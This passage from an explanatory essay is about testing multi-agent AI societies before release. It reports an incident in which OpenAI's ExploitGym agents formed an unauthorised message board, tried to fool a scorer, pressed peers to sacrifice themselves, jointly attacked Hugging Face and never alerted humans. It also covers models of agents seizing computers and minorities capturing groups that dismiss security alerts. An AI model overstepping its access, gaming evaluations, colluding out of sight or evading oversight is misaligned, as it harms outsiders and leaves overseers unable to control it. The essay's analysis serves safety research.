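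*When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026), which rebuilds AgentSociety and a similar system called CitySim, reports that simulating 500 agents for 7 to 10 days with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, costs about $130 to $200 and takes several days. That is about 4 cents per agent per simulated day. The 2023 town cost at least $40 per agent per simulated day, roughly a thousand times as much, though the two systems differ too much for an exact comparison.

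At 4 cents per agent per day, simulating 1,000 agents for 100 years would cost about $1.5 million, and simulating all 1,620 societies would cost about $2.4 billion. A large AI company could pay that. Time would be a bigger obstacle, because a simulation that takes several days to cover a week or so of city life runs only a few times faster than reality, so a century would take decades. The agents also add to their notes, but their underlying model does not learn from experience, so a hundred years of simulation would not test how innate drives turn into learned motives.

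### What these simulations have been checked against

To measure how believable the agents were, Park and colleagues interviewed them about their memories, plans and reactions. Human judges ranked the answers against those of simpler versions of the agents and of people playing the same roles. This was a reasonable test of whether the characters were convincing, but it could not show whether a real town would have behaved the same way.

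Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations of this kind in 2025 and concluded that validation was still the central problem. Many studies judged their simulations by whether the behaviour looked plausible. Older simulations with hand-written rules were already hard to validate, and Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make this worse because nobody can see directly why an agent acted as it did.

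Some newer work uses firmer standards. Depending on the case, *SocioVerse2* compares its results with observed changes in opinion, census trends, past procurement outcomes, official statistics or market data. It also warns that causal claims about the real world need separate evidence, and that agents may overrepresent Western, English-speaking views because of the text their models were trained on.

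Matching real data is less impressive if almost any agents would have matched it. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, examined EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models decide each month how much to work and spend. EconAgent became known partly for reproducing two regularities of real economies, Okun's law and the Phillips curve. Itkin showed that Okun's law, which links output to unemployment, follows from the simulation's bookkeeping and appears even if the agents' choices contain no economic behaviour. The Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation, did depend on how the agents decided. A designer can run the same check on a simulated society by replacing its agents with mindless ones. In a fishing simulation, for example, if the lake still has fish at the end of the year with mindless agents, the fish surviving in the original run was not evidence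 that the agents showed restraint.

Results can also depend on details that should not matter. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, cite work in which collective effects vanished or reversed once researchers enforced basic standards of validity. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such checks before drawing scientific conclusions from simulations.

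Designers of artificial agents also have no data on a real society of AIs to check a simulation against. Social scientists want their agents to resemble people, so they can compare a simulated city with a real one. But even if an agent reproduces human voting patterns perfectly, its designer still doesn't know what a thousand such agents would do if they ran a business together.

### Predicting a society without running it

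Designers would rather calculate the outcome than simulate it, but some theorists think this is impossible for many systems. An astronomer can work out where a planet will be in a thousand years without following every day of its orbit. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems allow no such shortcut, because no calculation reaches the answer much faster than the system itself does. He calls this computational irreducibility. The philosopher Mark Bedau used a related idea in 1997, when he defined a large-scale property as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the parts and their circumstances, but only by simulation.

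If societies of agents were irreducible in every respect, simulation would be the only method left, but it would also be a poor one. A simbox with 1,000 agents and no modern technology is a simplified model of the system that developers plan to release, and trusting it means assuming that the omitted details make little difference. Someone who thinks every detail matters has no more reason to trust the simbox than to trust an equation.

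#### Short-cuts for coarse questions

Israeli and Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that a system's broad behaviour can be predictable even when its details are irreducible. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update at once, each based on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. In one of these, rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. From most starting rows, this produces a pattern that looks chaotic.

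We can divide the row into blocks of three cells, call a block full if all three are black, and look only at every third step. A cell can belong to a stretch of three or more black cells only if it and its neighbours were black one step earlier. Tracing this back three steps shows that a block is full exactly when it and the blocks on either side were full at the previous look. A stretch of 21 full blocks therefore loses one block at each end between looks, leaving 21 − 2t blocks after t looks. We can predict without running the automaton that the stretch will disappear at the eleventh look.

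Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions like this for automata in every one of Wolfram's classes. At least one of those automata can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable, but its coarse behaviour can still be predicted.

This example refutes the general argument that designers must run a society to learn anything about it. Designers also mostly ask coarse questions, such as whether the fish survive, and rarely need to know which agent caught which fish. But the formula for full blocks, though exact, leaves out almost everything that rule 146 does. Designers need a coarse description that includes the properties they care about, and the automata example doesn't show that one exists for a society.

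#### One average agent in place of thousands

Itkin tried to find such descriptions for societies of language models. The method is to ask a model a few hundred to a few thousand questions from the simulation, fit a simple formula to its answers, and run the society with the formula in place of the model. For EconAgent, the formula has twelve adjustable numbers. The questions cost a few dollars, and the rest runs on a laptop.

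Whether this works depends mainly on what each agent perceives:

- If all agents react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, one average agent can stand in for the population. The error shrinks with 1/√N, so a society with 100 times as many agents has a tenth of the error.
- If agents react to something they share only with their own community, the error stops falling at a level that depends on the number of communities.
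- If they react only to their neighbours, the error need not shrink at all and may grow.

Misperceptions cause errors even without neighbours, because the average of many reactions can differ from the reaction to the average. For example, an agent's response might be the square of the signal it perceives. If half the agents perceive 0 and half perceive 2, their average response is 2, but an agent that perceived the average signal of 1 would respond with 1. Adding agents does not remove this error, and Itkin calculated the population at which it starts to dominate. That population was about 25,000 agents for spending decisions, which followed nearly a straight line, but only 29 for work decisions, where the error stayed the same from 100 agents to 3,200.

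Small errors can also build up over time. If the short-cut adds an error of at most ε at each step, and each step multiplies existing errors by at most L, then after T steps the error is at most

ε × (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

With L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε, however long the society runs. With L = 1.1, the limit after 100 steps is about 138,000ε, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. A society that tends to return to its usual state is therefore much easier to predict over a century than one in which small differences grow, as they did in Granovetter's crowd.

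Itkin applied the method to eight published simulations, including OASIS, AgentSociety and the town of 25 agents. Two predictions about how the error would change with size failed, and Itkin traced both failures to a response that levelled off sharply. The tests used reimplementations and fitted copies of the models' decisions, so they are better evidence about how errors scale than about what a full society would do. They also suit agents whose way of deciding stays the same, because a learning agent would need new questions and a new formula each time its motives changed.

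#### Predicting when a social mechanism fails

Wu and Xiao ask a narrower question, whether something that keeps order in a small group, such as gossip, will still do so in a large one. They break its effect in a population of N agents into parts:

E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N) + interactions

Each j is one way the mechanism can influence a decision. For gossip, q is the share of decisions in which an agent has heard a report about its partner, and Δ is how much a report changes what the agent gives. Researchers can often work out q from the program before running a simulation, and they can measure Δ by giving a model single decisions to make.

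In one simulation, agents followed simple rules and reacted to gossip in the same way throughout. Each victim of a cheat told four others, chosen at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions for which agents had relevant gossip fell from 75 percent to 1.3 percent, and cheats went almost unpunished. When a public record replaced private messages, the share stayed near 93 percent, and the effect of punishment stayed about the same as the population grew.

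Wu and Xiao predicted that the population at which gossip fails would be proportional to the number of agents each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts. The results of their first test did not fit this law. They suspected that agents were losing old reports early because they could store only 20, and when they removed that limit, the results fitted the law closely. But they had also changed how they measured the failure of gossip, so the second test does not prove that the limit caused the earlier mismatch.

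Language-model agents reacted differently to the same fact depending on how it was worded. When agents were told how many participants had reported a partner, they responded to that number but showed no detectable reaction to population size. When the message also gave the percentage, population size did affect their behavior. A designer could change how a large society behaves by rewriting one line of its notices.

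Wu and Xiao then ran whole groups with one scripted cheat. Among 8 agents, gossip led to ten punishments. Among 64, it reached none of 945 decisions. A tester who had run only the small group would have concluded that gossip keeps these agents honest. The calculation points to the failure using only a few single-agent questions.

Measured responses can go out of date quickly. In one model, the share of agents that gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from about 60 percent to 93 percent within days, although the model's name had not changed. The direction of an effect was usually more stable than its size.

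The method also requires a complete list of routes. Wu and Xiao decline to predict the overall outcome when they cannot identify every route. This rule is sensible, but it is severe when agents can invent things. For example, a group of 64 agents that found gossip too slow might set up a public list of cheats. The list would restore the punishment or let some agents ruin others with false reports, but the designers could not have included it in their calculation unless they had anticipated it.

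## The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing set up a message board, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. In about five days, some 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

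### How communication began

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software. Each agent got a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough compute to run for days.

Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

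All the agents installed software from one shared service, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of July 8, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a short note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About five hours earlier, other agents had started a smaller board that PHASEONE10841 did not know about, so communication began at least twice in the same run.

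The agents soon developed conventions. One created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had grown too long. Other agents then copied the idea, and one of their mailboxes collected 124 entries. Agents could also claim a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

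These rules worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Still, agents that found the board after July 13 adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages.

### A shared aim and a coordinator

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have gotten perfect scores by just submitting their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected. PHASEONE10841 passed this mistaken belief on as fact to the agent that took over its work.

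That successor, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], had the same task and a much larger budget. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Nobody had appointed it, though it had its predecessor's notes and plenty of time left.

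Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin an agent's chance of passing its own test. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One reluctant agent wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but another agent pressed it to keep its word, and it decided to go ahead.

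METR describes this as altruism towards peers and noticed no agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. But several of the volunteers it quotes believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose. The volunteering is therefore weaker evidence of generosity than giving in the donor game, where every gift reduces the donor's own resources.

### How 700 agents joined the attack

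The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems held records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On July 11, one agent announced that it had gained some access, and hundreds stopped their other work to join the attack. Among the 533 agents that METR counted as having been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, the share taking part rose rapidly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

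The jump resembles Granovetter's model of a riot, in which each person who joins makes others more likely to join. One agent's reasoning fits this explanation. It noted that the attack was outside its task's intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

But the agents also saw the same announcement, and about 95 percent of those in the attack ran on the same model, so they might have joined at about the same time even if they had ignored how many others had joined. METR's counts cannot separate the two explanations. A researcher could tell them apart by showing agents the same announcement with different numbers of participants, much as Wu and Xiao varied the number of reports about a cheat.

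### Objections

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One called it malicious and took no part in it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its access.

The group could also restrain a member. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. Both agents were using systems without permission. METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

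No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others thought they had no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

One report might have been enough to stop the attack. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that none would is about 1 in 170,000 (0.99¹²⁰⁰). But copies of the same model are not independent. If a model has no tendency to report, a thousand copies of it may be no more likely to do so than ten.

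### What moved the agents

METR had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and list the reasons they gave. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
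| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR thinks most were more interested in how the scorer worked. It estimates that this was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, and that about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the results carefully. Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most seem to have joined without orders.

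OpenAI traces the agents' readiness to collaborate to their training. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents was behind most of the attack. During training, agents could often use an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and the training process reinforced this. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

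According to OpenAI, its researchers rewarded cooperation through one tool, and the agents learned to cooperate through any channel they could find. If this is right, inferring the agents' learned motive from the designed drive would have given the wrong answer. METR did not investigate the training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own review.

### What OpenAI had tested and seen before

ExploitGym measures how well an agent attacks software, not how agents treat one another or outsiders. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of some agents, but mainly those its staff used for coding. Its technical report describes no earlier test of what thousands of agents would do if they could communicate.

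OpenAI had nevertheless seen such communication by accident:

- On May 12, an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file, and more agents began leaving notes over the following days.
- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the resulting message board.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using a board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
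- After the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it fail on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

The board returned only a day after it was deleted, which suggests that the deletion had not changed the agents' tendency to write messages. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents had not recognised the significance of the communication, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

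### Whether tests of single agents could have shown this

Testing one agent could have revealed part of the problem. On May 8, before the first known message, an agent in training responded to an impossible spreadsheet task by trying to get around its restrictions. A tester could give a single agent an impossible task and watch for the same response, but the test would have to be long, because OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board.

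A tester could also show a single agent a fake message board and record whether it joins in, stays out or tells a human. Flint and colleagues similarly recorded one agent's response to every possible memory of the naming game. But the tester would first have to think of using a message board, then write messages as persuasive as those the agents wrote to one another.

Rare behaviour is harder to catch, and a tendency that a small test will probably miss can still determine what a large group does. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a board. A test of 100 separate agents has about a 1 percent chance of including such an agent, while a run of 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. One founder is enough, since the others only have to find the board and reply.

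Some of the group's achievements also required more than one agent. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot use what it learns about the scorer from submitting, but it can arrange for other agents to receive that information. METR thinks a single agent would probably not have reached some of the group's results even with much more time, though it ran no experiment to confirm this.

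### Limits of the evidence

METR's records cover a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain entries that agents faked, though METR found only small-scale faking. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR cannot rule out that it was deliberately misleading.

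OpenAI chose the period and could remove confidential information, although METR says that, apart from the removals it points out, none hid anything important to its conclusions. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. It also could not run new tests on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not determine why they stopped, and nobody knows what the group would have done next.

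OpenAI considers the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew them away from their goals. That view is plausible for the attack, but less so for the agents' communication, which had been going on since May. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot.

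The agents also ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, so its products may behave differently. But OpenAI does not say whether the agents in those experiments could communicate. The incident also weakens Cannell's case for raising dangerous agents in a sealed world, since these agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them.

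The incident also did not test social drives like those Byrnes proposes. OpenAI had trained its model to collaborate, but had not designed drives to produce a good society, and did not intend these agents to form a society at all. A desire for approval might have made matters better or worse, depending on whose approval the agents wanted. On the board, one agent called another's discovery "BRILLIANT", so agents that wanted their peers' approval could have earned it by helping with the attack. Agents that cared more about the approval of the people at Hugging Face would have had a reason not to take part.

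## How designers can check a society before release

OpenAI's July test was about attacking software, not how agents treat one another. Designers who want a particular society have to test the agents as a group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a guide for organisations that control all the agents they deploy, warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

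No single check supports all four inferences. The following sequence starts with the cheapest checks, which can rule out a bad design before anyone pays for a large run:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Inference it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the intended society as measurable properties | Vague or conflicting aims | Properties that nobody thought of | None directly, but every later check depends on it |
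| Test single agents and pairs | Bad learned motives | Effects that need a group | Drive to learned motive |
| Analyse a simplified model | Thresholds in group size or settings | Whatever the model leaves out | Motives to society, small test to large |
| Run many populations with varied drives, sizes and durations | Typical outcomes and how much they vary | Rare failures, untested conditions | Motives to society, small or short test to large or long |
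| Add strangers, exploiters and committed minorities | Weakness to other agents | Partners that nobody built | Test to deployment |
| Search for settings that produce bad societies | Failures that ordinary runs rarely reach | How often those failures occur | Test to deployment |
| Release in stages with stop rules | Failures that appear only in real use | Slow changes, harm that stopping cannot undo | Small test to large, test to deployment |

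### Targets for the whole group

A specification needs targets for the society as a whole, because a society can miss its goals even when every member obeys the rules. Tennenholtz and Madmon, in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, describe research in which each lender treats creditworthy borrowers from two social groups equally, but the market as a whole can still treat the groups unequally.

Suppose two lenders each approve half of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. In one group the lenders decide independently, so 75 percent of these applicants get at least one offer. In the other group both lenders approve the same people, so only 50 percent do. A regulator who audited each lender separately would see equal approval rates and miss this gap.

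Designers should also set the tolerances, the length of a run and what counts as a failure before they see any results. Otherwise they can usually find some measure on which the society did well.

### What single agents and pairs can show

A test of one or two agents takes few resources and can reveal a bad motive early, but success may not carry over to a group. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups using Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups using the other models.

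Groups can also reverse a small difference between two cases and make it larger. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had groups of 12 agents decide whether to send a security alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents met in random pairs, earned points for making the same choice, and remembered their last five encounters. A lone agent had a 39 percent chance of dismissing one alert and a 34 percent chance of dismissing a second, almost identical one. In groups, agents dismissed the second alert more often than the first, by 28 percentage points.

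### Calculating thresholds from a simplified model

Magistrali and Shani then used records of these groups to predict what would happen if some agents always chose to dismiss. From runs without any such agents, they calculated g(d), an agent's average chance of dismissing when d of its last five partners had dismissed. If k of N agents always dismiss and the rest do so at rate m, the chance that a partner dismisses is roughly

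φ = [(N − k) × m + k] / N

Averaging g(d) over the memories that this φ would produce gives a new rate for the ordinary agents. The forecast is the value of m for which this calculation returns the same m.

Before running attacks with two, four and five committed agents, the researchers forecast rates of 59.9, 65.4 and 68.0 percent. The measured rates were 60.6, 65.8 and 68.5 percent. A constant guess of 65 percent would also have met their tolerance of 5 points either way, so the accuracy is less impressive than it looks. They also used one small model, and three other model families varied too little on these alerts to test the method. Still, designers could learn something about an attack from logs of ordinary behaviour, without staging it.

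A simplified model can also warn of a threshold beyond the largest group anyone has tested. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model misaligned agents that work together to seize computers and start more agents. In each period, N agents make a joint attempt that succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a share μ of the existing agents is lost whether or not the attempt succeeds. The population grows if κ × p(N) is greater than μ, so the critical success rate is p_crit = μ/κ. Larger groups succeed more often:

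p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate in a tested group of N_ref agents, and β measures how much extra members help. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In the example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the critical rate is 20 percent and β is 0.035. A group of 16 would die out, but any group larger than about 463 would grow, even though its agents are individually no more capable.

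Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and the figure of 463 is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.07, the threshold would be about 86, and if it were 0.0175, about 13,400. Nobody has measured β for this task. The model also assumes that there are always enough computers to seize and that larger groups are no easier to detect. Designers can use the model to decide which group sizes to test, but not to establish that a size is safe.

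### How many runs are enough

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds, since failures may take time to develop and spread. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests, argues that testers should evaluate an agent together with its environment. Neither recommendation specifies how many times to repeat the test, but designers can calculate this using simple probability.

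If a society fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n runs fails, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n, when p is small. That bound is about 14 percent after 20 runs, 1 percent after 300, and 0.1 percent after 3,000. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 runs.

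The n in this formula is the number of societies, so a run with 1,000 agents still counts as one. The runs also have to be independent. If designers train one set of agents and run it 300 times, they learn about that set, but training again with another random seed could produce agents that behave differently.

The bound covers only the conditions tested. If designers draw conditions at random and a rare one makes up 1 percent of the draws, 300 runs have about a 5 percent chance of never including it. The tests would then miss the problem even if every society under that condition failed. Designers who care about a particular condition therefore need to give it its own runs. If they split 300 runs evenly across ten conditions and no society fails, the bound for each condition is about 10 percent.

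Testing several designs also weakens the evidence that a passing design is safe. A design that fails in 1 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of passing a 300-run test. If designers test up to 14 such designs and release the first to pass, there is about an even chance that one will pass by luck. They can reduce this risk by testing the chosen design again with new random seeds.

Designers need separate runs for different group sizes and durations because a good result at one size or duration may not hold at another. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, the share of the agents' changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply as group size increased for two older models. Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured if at least three quarters of its ordinary agents chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. In one set of four runs with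 six committed agents, no group was captured within 20 rounds, but some groups were captured in another set that ran for 60 rounds.

### Strangers, exploiters and deliberate search

Background populations like those in Melting Pot can show how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. Designers can also include liars among those partners. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar. When that rate was raised, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of two smaller models fell to about 62 percent.

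When designers add a defence, they should measure the society with and without the attack. Magistrali and Shani tested whether agents resist a committed minority better when they can see one another's reasons. For one alert, the minority raised dismissals by 21 points when ordinary agents' reasons were hidden, but did not raise them when the reasons were visible. For the other alert, groups that saw genuine reasons reacted less to the attack than groups that saw random words of the same length. But the groups that saw genuine reasons dismissed the alert more often even without the attack, and the minority captured them 39 rounds sooner on average. A designer who measured only the reaction to the attack would have thought the defence had worked.

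Designers can also search for failures. A program can vary the map, the group size, the wording of instructions or the mix of partners, and keep the changes that lower the society's score. People can also do the searching, as in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), where 20 AI researchers probed agents in a live laboratory for two weeks. The paper explains that one concrete failure is enough to demonstrate a weakness, whereas showing robustness requires extensive evidence.

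If designers search for conditions that make the society fail and find none, that is weak evidence that the intended society will form, because they may have searched in the wrong places. Any failures they do find can't be used to estimate how common failure will be, since the search deliberately targets bad conditions. Designers have to judge how likely the failing conditions are after release, then either change the agents or prevent those conditions. If they change the agents, they need fresh runs, because the new version may fail under other conditions.

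### Release in stages

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that higher-risk sectors may require tests in a sealed environment before agents can affect anything outside it.

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring how their collective abilities grow. In their model, designers who keep doubling from 16 agents pass the threshold of 463 when they go from 256 to 512. At 512, additions would exceed losses by only about 1.4 percent, so the designers would have time to act, though they might not notice such slow growth. If they went straight to 10,000 agents, additions would exceed losses by about 41 percent.

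Designers need to write a stop rule for each stage in advance. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that react to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking most of the resources. A mild warning could slow down certain agents, while a severe one would pause all non-essential activity until people understood the cause. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the triggers secret because they expect advanced agents to stay just below any limit the agents know about.

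A stop must also cover any work that agents have handed to others, and it may not change what the remaining agents have learned. In four runs, Magistrali and Shani removed the committed agents after those agents had captured the group. All four groups left the captured state but later re-entered it. OpenAI's deletion of the first message board likewise helped for only a few days.

#### How people react

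Even a careful staged release can miss changes in how people behave. In *AGI-Complete Evaluation* (2024), Joel Leibo compares advanced AI with social media, whose effects were delayed because they depended on people changing their habits. He expects such changes to take months or a few years. They can speed up once they start, because each person who changes gives others more reason to change too.

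Leibo's example is an assistant that books tables at many restaurants and cancels all but one. A single user who does this causes little trouble, but if everyone does it, restaurants have to charge cancellation fees or stop taking bookings by phone. Phone bookings without cancellation fees worked only because making dozens of calls was tedious. A release to a few hundred users might not reveal this problem, because the users would be satisfied and too few to change how restaurants take bookings.

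Leibo still recommends simulating societies of agents, since better AI will make the simulated people more realistic. He also points to the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. Designers could ask which actions their agents make easier and which customs depend on those actions being hard. They could then simulate restaurants that change their rules in response. This would improve the test, but it would still cover only reactions that somebody anticipated or that the simulated people produced.

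### A plan for a small society with envy and guilt

Suppose designers want to release groups of ten agents, each group with its own orchard like the one in Harvest. The agents have envy and guilt and can fine one another. Each fine reduces rewards by the same amounts as in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues. The limits below are illustrative.

A run passes only if it meets every one of these targets:

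- At the end, the orchard has at least half as many apples as at the start.
- The group gathers at least 60 percent of the most it could gather sustainably.
- Equality is at least 0.8, and the poorest agent earns at least half the average.
- Fines destroy at most 5 percent of the points earned from apples. Each fine destroys 51 points, so this allows one fine per 1,020 apples.

A group too guilty to eat could meet every target except the one for gathering. The designers therefore start by giving single agents a lead over scripted companions, and they reject any setting that makes the agents stop gathering. They repeat the test with two rooms and a button.

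A simplified model can then show how group size might affect fines. Suppose that an agent is level with everyone except one greedy picker, who is g points ahead. If the agent fines the picker, the picker loses its lead, but the agent falls 1 point behind each of the other N − 2 agents. For an agent with envy alone, the fine raises its utility if

[α / (N − 1)] × [g − (N − 2)] > 1

With α = 5, the picker's lead has to exceed 3.8 points in a group of five, 9.8 in a group of ten and 21.8 in a group of twenty, so larger groups might tolerate much greedier picking. The calculation leaves out the smoothing of scores and what agents learn from fines, so it is a guide to what to look for, not a prediction of the exact threshold.

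The designers then run whole groups, training new agents with a new seed each time:

| Test | Conditions | Runs for each | Total runs | Upper bound per condition if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high envy and guilt | 9 | 20 | 180 | 14% |
| Best setting, ten agents | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1% |
| Groups of five and twenty | 2 | 60 | 120 | 5% |
| Runs ten times as long | 1 | 30 | 30 | 10% |
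| Strangers | 12 | 30 | 360 | 10% |
| Search for bad settings | Chosen by the search | Varies | 200 | None |

The strangers are greedy pickers, agents that fine everyone, agents that never fine, and agents that earn three times as much per apple. Each of the 12 conditions adds one, two or three strangers of a single kind. The designers also record how the harmless strangers fare, so a group cannot score well by driving them out. The search varies the map, how far agents can see and how fast apples grow back.

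The whole plan takes 1,190 runs. Thirty of these are ten times as long as the others, so the plan uses about as much computing as 1,460 ordinary runs. If the best setting fails once in its 300 runs, the designers follow a rule they wrote beforehand, such as accepting a bound of 1.6 percent on the failure rate or starting again with a new design.

If everything passes, the designers release agents into one orchard for a month, then ten orchards, then 100. They stop if the apples fall below half their starting number, if fines exceed the limit, or if agents do something the specification doesn't cover, such as opening a channel between orchards. Someone with no stake in the launch decides whether to restart. After 300 orchard-months without a failure, the designers could estimate that an orchard's monthly failure rate is below about 1 percent, but only if the orchards and months were independent.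 If agents in different orchards can communicate, 100 orchards may form a single society of 1,000 agents, far larger than any group in the plan.

### What developers and institutes test now

Published tests of groups of agents are still rare. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, wrote that developers tested their systems in isolation, although these systems would soon interact. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found little change by 26 August 2026 in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. The only group tests in system cards were some basic tests of what groups can do, in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents compete at running businesses.

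In August 2026 experiments that Anthropic published outside its system cards, 45 cooperating agents found 266 weaknesses in software, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. But the cooperating agents could search more of the software, and within the same parts the two methods were about equally efficient.

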